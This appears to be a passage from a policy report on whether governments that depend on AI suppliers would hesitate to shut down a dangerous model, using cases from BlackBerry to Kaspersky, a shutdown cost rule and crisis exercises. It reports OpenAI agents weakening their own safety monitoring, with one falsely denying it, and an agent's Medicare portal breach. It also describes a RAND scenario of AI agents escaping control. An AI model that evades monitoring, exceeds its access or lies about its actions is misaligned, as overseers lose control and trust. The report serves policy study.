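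On 10 November, Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to report incidents quickly and let the country's AI Safety Institute independently check their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, and the government had not yet set the fines (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)).

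The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime, which would apply to a company that develops a model that behaves harmfully and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. The government plans to put its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

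In the Medicare case, quick reporting would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia after recording the breach, but not the 54 days before that, when the company may not have known what its agent had done. Independent checks might catch such behaviour earlier. None of the six duties in Bot Mutiny's account would require a company to withdraw a model when the government tells it to.

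### What did OpenAI's American customers do?

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, which was the afternoon of 9 September in Washington. GSA announced its new agreement with OpenAI on 10 September. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had told GSA about the break-in. GSA went ahead with the agreement, which took effect on 1 October, a week after the story became public.

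On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence at a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

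These two cases did less visible damage than the Medicare breach, but they should concern the Pentagon more because it relies on OpenAI to run the safety software around OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's agents can weaken the company's monitoring of its own work, the Pentagon has reason to ask how well similar software would work on a classified network.

No US agency has announced that it suspended its use of OpenAI's products over any of these incidents. The US government's most visible step on AI safety that autumn was the White House accord of 29 September. It came five days after Albanese's rebuke, but the administration had presumably been negotiating it for longer.

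### Does dependence explain the difference?

| Incident | Government | What it had bought | Response | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | US Defense Department | Nothing yet | Announced an agreement with xAI | 6 days |
| Grok's posts | Turkey | Nothing reported | Blocked some posts | 1 day |
| Grok's images | Indonesia and Malaysia | Nothing reported | Blocked Grok for up to three weeks | About 2 weeks |
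| Grok's images | US Defense Department | A $2 million commitment | Announced wider use | About 2 weeks |
| Medicare breach | Australia | Small contracts and models on GovAI | Public rebuke, then plans for a regulator | 5 and 52 days after the prime minister's office learned of it |
| Medicare breach | US agencies | ChatGPT across the government | No announced suspension; new agreement took effect | 1 week after the story became public |

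At first sight the customers were more forgiving. The blocks came from governments with no known stake in xAI, while the Pentagon kept buying.

But governments that weren't customers also reacted differently from one another. Britain and the European Union, which didn't rely on Grok, investigated it without blocking it. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, largely because their laws made it easy and the images offended widely held values. Turkey acted to protect its president from insult. A country's laws and politics seem to predict its reaction at least as well as its purchases do.

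Operational dependence explains very little about the American reaction to Grok. In July 2025 and January 2026, hardly anyone in the Pentagon was using Grok for work, and dropping it would not have stopped any work. The department wanted a future supplier that would soon accept the "all lawful use" terms Anthropic was resisting. A government may be lenient with a company whose products it hopes to use, long before it depends on them.

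Australia doesn't seem to have stopped using OpenAI's products, even though it used them lightly, had other models on the same platform, and was angry enough to consider new criminal laws. This counts against the view that dependence was decisive. The simplest explanation is that a suspension would have done nothing about the danger, and that the direct harm was small. ABC News reported that the data the agent took has since been made public.

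Dependence is a more plausible explanation for the American response to OpenAI. In late September, the Pentagon was removing the last of Claude from its classified systems, and Michael had just said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT. Suspending OpenAI that week would have left the Pentagon without two leading suppliers while it was still moving targeting work from one to the other. That gave officials who worried about the agents a strong practical reason to wait.

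But there is no public evidence that officials had that discussion. They may never have considered a suspension, perhaps for the same reason as Australia, since the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not a product they had bought. They may also have taken smaller steps that outsiders would probably not hear about, such as turning off agents while keeping the chatbot, delaying an upgrade, or asking the provider for its logs.

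The same government had already acted against AI models its own staff valued, first by banning Claude and then by imposing export controls in June 2026. It imposed those controls after a weakness was discovered in a model already on sale, so restricting access could reduce the danger.

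## How have governments treated other suppliers they could not easily replace?

Governments have relied on AI companies for only a few years, but on makers of phones, software, rockets and aircraft for much longer. US officials have sometimes had reason to act against one of these suppliers, or have seen a court prepare to do so, when the government could not easily replace it.

### An exemption for BlackBerry users

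In 2005 many federal officials read their email on a BlackBerry. Its Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), had lost a lawsuit to NTP, an American company, over NTP's patents on wireless email. James Spencer, a federal judge in Virginia, was considering an injunction that would end RIM's service in the United States.

The government was not a party to the case, but in November the Justice Department filed a statement to protect the government's own access. The department called it "imperative" to find a way to keep federal BlackBerrys working, according to Fox News, which put the number of government users at up to 200,000. *Networking* (2005) quotes the department's argument that an injunction would "literally" stop RIM from providing services that federal, state and local governments needed.

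NTP was willing to exempt the government. It had little to gain from refusing, because under US law a patent owner can claim compensation when the government uses an invention but cannot stop that use. But it was hard to identify the government's users. RIM had said that as many as 10% of its 3 million American subscribers worked for federal or state authorities, and eWeek's *Government Asks Court for BlackBerry Support* reported that the Justice Department worried the companies could not easily tell which ones.

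The Justice Department wanted 90 days just to list the workers who would need an exemption from a BlackBerry shutdown, according to Out-Law. It later gave the court a list of 138 agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006). It still saw "serious questions" about how to keep the service running for those agencies alone, according to *BlackBerry shutdown worries feds* (Wong, 2006). NTP proposed to give everyone else 30 days' notice (Out-Law, *BlackBerry users to get 30-day warning of shutdown*).

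Spencer held a hearing on 24 February 2006 but did not rule on the injunction. A week later RIM paid NTP $612.5 million to settle, so nobody found out whether an exemption would have worked. The size of the payment suggests that RIM took the threat of a shutdown seriously despite the government's filings.

Most of these officials could have gone back from their BlackBerrys to reading email at a desk. This would have been slower and less convenient, and perhaps worse in an emergency, but few depended on a BlackBerry the way a targeting cell depends on Maven. The government still sent lawyers to court to protect its access, which suggests that agencies may resist a shutdown even when it would not stop their work.

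The exemption was a reasonable request in a patent case because continued use would have harmed only the patent holder, NTP, which the government could have compensated. It would be much harder to justify for a dangerous AI model, since the exempted copies could be the ones doing the most sensitive work. The same problem identifying users would arise, though. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not tell which were foreigners.

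### Microsoft's free upgrades

Microsoft's case began with a free offer, much like the ones AI companies made in 2025. Russian hackers had stolen data from several federal agencies in 2020, partly through a weakness in a Microsoft product. When President Biden asked technology companies for help the next year, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year's free use of the security tools in G5, its most expensive government licence.

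Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that they expected agencies to keep the tools and start paying for them. Many agencies had the G3 licence and had refused for years to upgrade to G5, which cost nearly 60% more. Microsoft's consultants now worked inside the agencies to install the tools and train staff. Its salespeople advised customers to save money by dropping rival products, which also removed alternatives they could have gone back to. The salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer began paying when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023.

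Microsoft said that agencies were free to buy elsewhere and that it had acted at the administration's urgent request. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said his department had no favourite but "we knew it worked". Even if both were right, agencies could still have found it hard to switch. Tillipman, the procurement scholar who later criticised the $1 AI deals, called the Microsoft offer a classic example of lock-in. ProPublica has also compared the Microsoft offer with the AI deals. But agencies could try several companies' AI models at the same time for next to nothing, while Microsoft was selling a single bundle.

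In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a federal investigation, explains how:

1. The hackers obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Nine months after discovering the theft, Microsoft still didn't know how they had got it.
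2. They used the key to forge tokens, the digital passes that tell a mail server a user has logged in.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Because of another flaw, Microsoft's servers accepted it for business and government accounts too, so the hackers could have opened almost any mailbox on the service in the world.
4. The State Department noticed unusual activity in June and told Microsoft, which had not detected the theft itself.

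The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It asked the company's leaders to publish a plan for reform and to consider delaying new features until security improved. It said Microsoft should be held to the highest standards because its products are critical to national security and the economy.

In May 2024, weeks after the board's report came out, the Pentagon was planning to buy more from Microsoft. Under a draft memo, every part of the department would start upgrading to Microsoft's top licence, E5, by 3 June (Axios' *Pentagon weighs Microsoft licensing upgrades* (2024)). Senators Schmitt and Wyden (2024), who are from opposing parties, accused the department of "doubling down on a failed strategy". They wanted it to use several vendors and more open-source software, so that a single flaw would expose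 less of the military.

By June 2025 the Pentagon had more than 2 million E5 licences. Its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, was considering cutting that number to save money, not because of the hack, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon reviewing Microsoft 365 licenses as part of DOGE-related cuts*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a five-year agreement for Microsoft products worth about $9.7 billion (Department of War, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). That is $1.9 billion a year, about 240 times what it had initially committed to the four AI companies in 2025. Kirsten Davies, who had ordered Claude's removal that spring, called the deal "a foundational investment in decision advantage".

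Officials may have considered the danger and still made these purchases. The State Department caught the hackers because it had paid for the G5 licence, which included a log of who opened each mailbox. An agency worried about another attack had a good reason to buy the same tools, and moving millions of people to a new email system would have created new security risks. Still, it is uncomfortable that a failure in Microsoft's product gave its customers a reason to buy more from Microsoft.

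### Approval for a product already in use

The government's approval of another Microsoft product, GCC High, provides stronger evidence of dependence. GCC High is a set of cloud services for sensitive government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a small office within GSA, reviews the security of such services. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of GCC High from internal records and interviews.

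The Justice Department approved GCC High after its own review and began using it in 2020. FedRAMP began its review that April, and its rules let other agencies adopt the product in the meantime. Its staff asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. After 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of work, they still had no diagrams they considered adequate. In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

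Microsoft and the Justice Department both objected. At a meeting in December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat on Microsoft's side of the table and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had personally approved GCC High, and leaving it would have been expensive and technically difficult for her department. Defence contractors had begun using it too, and some feared that without FedRAMP's approval they might be breaking Pentagon rules.

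A new FedRAMP director restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. In its summary, the team gave as a reason that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions.

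FedRAMP officials recorded that existing use of GCC High had influenced their security decision, which makes this case better evidence than most accounts of dependence. They could not tell whether GCC High was safe. If agencies adopt an AI model while evaluators are still testing it, the evaluators could easily find, as FedRAMP did, that refusing approval has become too disruptive.

The Justice Department was an important Microsoft customer and also the agency that would have had to bring a case if the company had lied to the government about security. No public evidence suggests that this conflict of interest affected how the department treated Microsoft. A government that both uses an AI model and regulates its maker could have the same conflict.

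### The review of SpaceX's contracts

On 5 June 2025, Donald Trump and Elon Musk quarrelled in public. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save "Billions and Billions of Dollars" was to end Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk threatened to retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, but soon changed his mind.

Four days later, GSA official Josh Gruenbaum asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to list their contracts with Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX (DePaolo, in *Trump Aides Looked Into Killing Contracts With Elon Musk’s SpaceX*). The agencies had to fill in "scorecards" showing what each contract was worth and whether another company could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

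SpaceX held about $22 billion in federal contracts when President Trump and Elon Musk fell out in 2025. The White House then ordered a review of the company's contracts, according to Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say* (2025). People familiar with the order said the review was meant to prepare for possible retaliation, and one called it "political ammunition". The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had decided they could not eliminate most of the contracts because the Defense Department and NASA needed them (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital*, 2025).

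The president wanted to act, but when officials asked agencies whether they could manage without the supplier, the answer was mostly no. This is close to a direct test of dependence, but the public accounts rely on unnamed sources and do not identify the contracts that officials thought they could cut. Musk had also retracted some of his attacks by mid-June, so Trump had less reason to retaliate.

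The quarrel had little lasting effect on SpaceX's military business. In June 2025, Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for the company in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 SpaceX was under contract for the shield's satellites.

SpaceX appears to have charged the Pentagon more because it was hard to replace. Jeans's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* describes a dispute over attack drones that connect to the company's Starlink satellites. The Pentagon had been paying about $5,000 per connection. Within weeks of the war's start, SpaceX executives said it should pay $25,000 a month, the rate for aircraft. Pentagon officials objected that a drone used the connection for only minutes or hours before it blew up, but they agreed to the increase, which nearly doubled the cost of a $30,000 drone.

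Musk called the report "false" and a Pentagon spokesman called it "wrong", but neither identified an error. Jeans's sources were five people and Pentagon documents. No other company offered a comparable network, and the Pentagon said it was looking for competitors. At the same time, it was considering more than 3,500 additional subscriptions.

Starlink, like an AI model in a provider's cloud, works only while its supplier keeps it running. In 2022 Musk ordered the service off in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive, according to earlier Reuters reporting that Jeans cites. On 1 March 2026, the day after the attack on Iran began, Musk wrote that using commercial Starlink terminals on weapons broke SpaceX's terms and that the company shut down terminals used this way when it found them.

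Frontier AI providers share some of SpaceX's bargaining power. Like SpaceX, which gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, they have large commercial businesses, so losing government contracts would hurt them less than it would hurt an ordinary defence contractor. But AI companies overtake one another within months, which makes them easier to replace. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. It could not have replaced SpaceX that quickly, because a rival would need years to build rockets and launch thousands of satellites.

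SpaceX owns xAI, so the military now depends on one company for both satellite launches and an AI model. Staff who use GenAI.mil could easily do without Grok, but an official who wanted to punish the company over Grok would still have to consider the military's reliance on its launches. Nothing public suggests that SpaceX has threatened to link the two, but officials might hesitate even without a threat.

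### Can the government bar a company it needs?

The US government can suspend a company from new contracts temporarily, usually during an investigation, or debar it for a set period, generally up to three years. Exclusion is meant to protect the government from dishonest or unreliable contractors rather than to punish them.

The US rules that bar companies from federal contracts have an exception for suppliers the government needs. Agencies may not award contracts to a barred company unless the agency head finds a "compelling reason", according to the general rule as three agencies reworded it in a 2002 notice reproduced by Wifcon. Examples in the Defense Department's own rules, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Effect of listing*, include cases where only the barred company can supply what is needed or where the need is urgent. Defense officials who use the exception must notify the General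 Services Administration in writing.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, also called *Effect of listing*, is stricter. It requires that losing the contractor would both seriously harm the agency's programmes and prevent it from meeting its mission requirements. A sole supplier of essential software might qualify, but the supplier of a merely convenient product probably would not.

Barring a company also doesn't normally cancel its existing contracts, which an agency can let run unless its head decides otherwise. If the government barred an AI provider, an office with two years left on its contract could keep using the model, and an office that needed a new contract could ask for an exception.

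In practice, officials may never need the exception. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that Microsoft's free upgrades might have broken the rules against gifts from contractors. A company can lose the right to government contracts for such a violation, but he thought this was highly unlikely for one as large as Microsoft.

### Boeing avoids a conviction

Two of Boeing's 737 Max airliners crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that later heard the case, explained that prosecutors had investigated Boeing for concealing safety information.

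Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have endangered Boeing's position as a federal contractor. The Pentagon would have struggled without Boeing, which makes the Air Force's newest refuelling tankers and in March 2025 was chosen to build the next American fighter jet, the F-47.

In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, did not approve the deal. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026.

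There is no good public evidence that the government spared Boeing because it needed the aircraft. The Justice Department said a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment (Fortune (2025)). A year earlier, prosecutors had been ready to accept a guilty plea, which would have put Boeing's contracts at much the same risk as a conviction at trial. If a conviction had led to a ban, the Pentagon could have used the compelling-reason exception to keep buying. The presidency also changed hands between the two deals, which may explain the softer terms better than dependence does.

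The US government was much firmer with the 737 Max than with Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane three days after its second crash, slightly later than China and the European Union, and kept it out of service for 20 months. The order covered only that model of airliner, so airlines lost the use of hundreds of planes but the military kept its Boeing tankers and fighters.

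An AI regulator could similarly withdraw one model and let its maker keep selling the others. That would work well if the fault were limited to that model. The aviation agency had clear legal authority to ground a plane, but no federal agency has similar authority over AI models.

### Removing Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs access to nearly every file on a computer, so it would also be useful for spying. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security was concerned about links between some officials at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and Russian intelligence, and about Russia's power to make the company help, according to C4ISRNET (2017).

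GSA removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors on 11 July 2017 (Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017)). On 13 September, Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products. They had 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it, with no deadline for finishing. Some reports said agencies had to finish within 90 days, but the law firm Thompson Hine (2017) noted that they only had to start by then.

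Agencies could choose from many other antivirus products, and no public account describes work stopping because they lost Kaspersky's. They still had three months before they had to begin removing it. Large organisations need time to find where a product is installed and plan its removal, even when they barely depend on it, so a slow exit, such as the Pentagon's 180 days to remove Claude, is weak evidence of dependence.

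Homeland Security cited what Russia could do through Kaspersky's software and did not wait for proof of an attack on an agency. The government had proof of a serious break-in at Microsoft and still bought more from the company. The availability of substitutes probably explains part of this difference, but so does nationality. Officials suspected Kaspersky of serving a hostile government but regarded Microsoft as a careless American company that had itself been a victim.

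In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or cybersecurity services to anyone in the United States, according to a later note on CISA's online copy of the 2017 order *BOD 17-01*. The ban was close to a shutdown order, and it came seven years after the government told its own agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products. Commerce used powers over technology from foreign adversaries, so it could not ban OpenAI or Anthropic the same way.

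### Comparing the five cases

These five cases became public through court records, official reports or journalism. They show that governments sometimes hesitate to act against suppliers they need, but not how often. The news rarely covers an agency that quietly drops a supplier and manages well without it, or one that keeps a supplier without anyone outside the agency questioning it.

| Case | Pressure to act | Evidence of dependence | What the government did | Likeness to an AI provider |
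|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry, 2005–2006 | A court might end the service over patents | Up to 200,000 government users; Justice Department called the service essential | Asked for an exemption; the companies settled | Close as a threatened shutdown, but nobody thought the product was dangerous |
| Microsoft, 2021–2026 | Serious break-ins and a critical federal report | FedRAMP reviewers cited agencies already using GCC High | Approved GCC High and bought more Microsoft products | Closest: free offers, lock-in and safety that reviewers could not confirm |
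| SpaceX, 2025–2026 | The president's quarrel with Musk | Agencies reportedly could not do without most contracts | Kept most contracts and reportedly accepted a price rise | Close in bargaining power, but rivals need years to catch up |
| Boeing, 2021–2026 | 346 deaths and a fraud charge | Major military aircraft; experts saw a risk to its contracts | Grounded the 737 Max, but later dropped the charge | Moderate: a regulator can stop one product and spare the company |
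| Kaspersky, 2017–2024 | Fear of Russian spying | Little; many substitutes | Ordered agencies to remove it, then banned sales to everyone seven years later | Close as a software removal, but the company was foreign and easy to replace |

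## Would a dependent government hesitate to order a shutdown?

A government that depends on an AI model loses more by shutting it down, so its officials could reasonably want somewhat stronger evidence of danger first. They would be wrong to wait longer than the extra loss justifies. But even officials who judged this perfectly could act too late if their government had let a shutdown become very disruptive.

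No government has publicly had to decide whether to order a shutdown of a model it depends on because the model might escape human control. Arguments about what a government would do come from writers on AI risk, procurement and security, and from exercises in which officials act out a crisis.

### Why officials might wait

A government that orders a shutdown accepts a certain, immediate loss to prevent a harm that might never happen. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that grew out of a discussion at the British Foreign Office, notes that whatever a shutdown would break is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to oppose it. Those people know what they would lose, whereas the people a shutdown would save don't know who they are. If it works, nobody can prove they were in danger. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests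 that governments may not worry enough to make plans for stopping dangerous AI until there is an actual emergency.

An official who buys a model and also judges its safety has a personal reason to delay a shutdown, because ordering one would suggest that buying the model was a mistake. In the dispute over Microsoft's GCC High, the Justice Department official who had approved the product defended it against the government's security reviewers.

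The government might also feel it has to protect the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns of "charity hazard", in which companies take less care because they expect the government to rescue them. It argues that this could happen in frontier AI if officials consider the industry critical to the economy or national security. Officials who would rescue a company after a disaster might well hesitate to close it beforehand.

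In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested federal loan guarantees for AI infrastructure, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). After immediate criticism, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Such guarantees would have put government money at risk in a company that the government was also buying from and trying to regulate.

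Officials may also need the provider to tell them that something is wrong. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, nearly three months after it happened. A provider that reports a serious fault may lose customers, so it has a reason to investigate longer before reporting. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) therefore treats the question of whose knowledge counts as part of any power to stop an AI system, along with who may use the power and what evidence justifies it.

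Rivalry with another state makes a shutdown look more dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that countries relying on humans for defence may fall behind those that give more power to AI. They expect limits on AI to come under more pressure the more value those limits sacrifice, and a wartime shutdown could sacrifice a great deal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that if countries without their own frontier AI companies lose access to the best models, their defences suffer while attackers keep models that are nearly as good. A government that shut down its own cyber defence model could end up in the same position.

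*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Governments also don't always give in to pressure from rivals. Trump banned Claude hours before the war on Iran began, although the military kept using it for months.

### Why they might act anyway

A government that uses a model heavily has something to lose from a shutdown, but it also learns about the model. Its analysts read the model's answers every day, and on a classified network they see work that the provider can't. They might notice a fault before anyone else, though a model that was hiding its aims would presumably behave well when they used it too.

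A large customer can also make demands. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes public funding and procurement as leverage for getting more information from developers. This leverage probably fades with time. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future*, which draws on Kurdistan's experience, warns that a public body can set conditions before it builds a system into its work but will find this far harder afterwards.

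Sometimes a government can get a company to hold back a model just by asking. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Perez says the company complied under protest and the government relied on voluntary agreements. But the model was not yet on sale, so no agency lost a tool it was using.

A government can order a shutdown more easily if it has a second provider ready, because it loses little by dropping the first. This doesn't help if both companies' models have the same fault.

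Fear of a supplier's power could also push a government to act. Emil Michael's alarm about depending on Claude is an example of this fear. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an argument over who sets the limits on military AI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further, calling it "always untenable" for a private company to set binding ethical terms for the US government.

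A government that fears a supplier's control may want to take over the model rather than shut it down. According to the Cairo Review, such disputes make nationalisation plausible. A government that owned an AI company would have even more to lose from shutting down its models, and it would have no outside supplier to blame.

The US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the best evidence that a government customer can move quickly. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier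 to block the method.

American officials ordered the shutdown within days, on evidence that Anthropic disputed. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, only a small group had access to Mythos 5, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Hardly anyone had had time to build their work around the new ones. The episode shows that officials can act quickly when a shutdown barely disrupts their own agencies, but it gives little evidence of what they would do if the disruption were serious.

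People also fail to stop machines they don't depend on. Perez describes a man who fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later.

Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. This suggests that many failures to stop AI have nothing to do with reluctance, although the analysis might not identify an official who had both the authority and the means but waited anyway.

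### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple rule shows how dependence affects the timing. Order the shutdown when

p × H × r > L

Here p is the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, H is the harm from that catastrophe, r is the share of the risk a shutdown would remove, and L is the loss from shutting down. The left side is the harm the government can expect to avoid.

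All the figures in this example are invented. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A shutdown would remove only 90% of the risk, because a few copies of the model might survive. Without the model, the government would lose 2 units a day until it had a substitute.

If the substitute takes 30 days, L is 60, and officials should act once p is above 60 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.7%. If it takes 300 days, L is 600 and the threshold is about 6.7%. If evidence against the model raises p from zero by 0.1 percentage points a day, the government with the quick substitute acts after about 7 days, and the one with the slow substitute after about 67. Both governments follow the same rule, so the extra 60 days come entirely from the slower substitute.

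| Invented situation | H × r | L | Threshold for p | Days until p reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute in 30 days | 9,000 | 60 | 0.7% | 7 |
| Substitute in 300 days | 9,000 | 600 | 6.7% | 67 |
| 300 days, but staff can do half the model's work | 9,000 | 300 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 300 days, in a war that makes each day cost five times as much | 9,000 | 3,000 | 33% | 333 |
| 300 days, and other models have the same fault, so r is 0.3 | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 200 |

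Nobody could estimate p precisely enough to tell 6% from 7%, but officials don't seem to regard probabilities of this size as absurd. DiMolfetta (2026), writing in Nextgov/FCW, reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department. Their answers were about AI in general, and the chance that any particular model will cause a catastrophe would normally be much lower.

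The rule also compares shutting down now with never shutting down, so it leaves out what happens during the wait. If the model is dangerous and has a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe each day, the 60 extra days carry a 26% chance of catastrophe. But the wait might also produce evidence that the model is safe.

Officials can also shut down part of a system. Suppose that turning off only the agents that act on the internet would remove 60% of the risk for a tenth of the loss. With the slow substitute, that step is worth taking once p passes 1%, much sooner than a full shutdown. But it also weakens the case for shutting down the rest, which would remove another 30% of the risk and add 540 units of loss. That is worthwhile only when p is above 18%. A government that took the partial step early might then leave the rest of the model running for a long time, which these figures would justify.

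The rule treats the government as a single person who counts every gain and loss in full. A real official might count the whole loss from a shutdown but only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, because most of that harm would fall on other people or on a later administration. This official would wait to order a shutdown until p reached 6.7%, even with a substitute 30 days away, and until it reached 67% with the slow substitute.

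### What did officials choose in exercises?

RAND, an American research organisation, has run games about AI crises. Rich Girven counts 52 sessions in a year, across nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", the scenario closest to a shutdown decision.

RAND ran the game four times, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in one session, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the senior members of the president's National Security Council for two hours. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through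 computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

Every group wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, and to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it. The players doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They asked for ways to turn off only the riskiest systems, and for estimates of the economic and social damage that emergency measures would cause. Once they knew that AI was responsible, every group also wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

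Smith and colleagues do not list dependence on an AI provider among the players' reasons for caution. The players had little reason to raise it, because the dangerous agents were not a product the government had bought and built into its work. But in every session, at least some players wanted plans to keep developing AI during the attack, because they expected to need it for defence. Many also noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need those companies' help to understand the agents. A government in that position would find it hard to shut down the whole industry, even if it could do without any one company.

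Shamir and colleagues' exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to testing dependence. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

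These officials did discuss the drawbacks of acting against the company, which would mean admitting that the government had failed to oversee FlowGPT properly and turning against a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to measure the model's risks and had to rely on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased. Part of the delay arose simply because they had not agreed in advance what counted as a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing.

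Later in the game, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. This made r in the rule much smaller, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the criminals. The exercise is good evidence that officials notice when acting against a company they have supported would hurt them politically. It is weaker evidence about operational dependence, because the state mainly stood to lose money and reputation, and the danger came from criminals rather than from a model out of control.

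A smaller American exercise focused more on officials' uncertainty than on their dependence on AI providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a Washington session where participants received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier company might have lost control of an AI system, then signs of foreign interference, and later signs of a possible Chinese breakthrough. They struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The institute's account doesn't report whether any team tried to shut down the company's systems.

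A better test would give two groups the same evidence about the same model, but tell only one of them that military planning and cyber defence would suffer without it. Any difference in when they ordered a shutdown would show the effect of dependence. RAND could probably recruit enough people, since its sessions on an AI-designed virus involved 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

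### What would make a shutdown less costly?

A government can lower L before an emergency, but most ways of doing so cost something in ordinary years, when nobody needs a shutdown.

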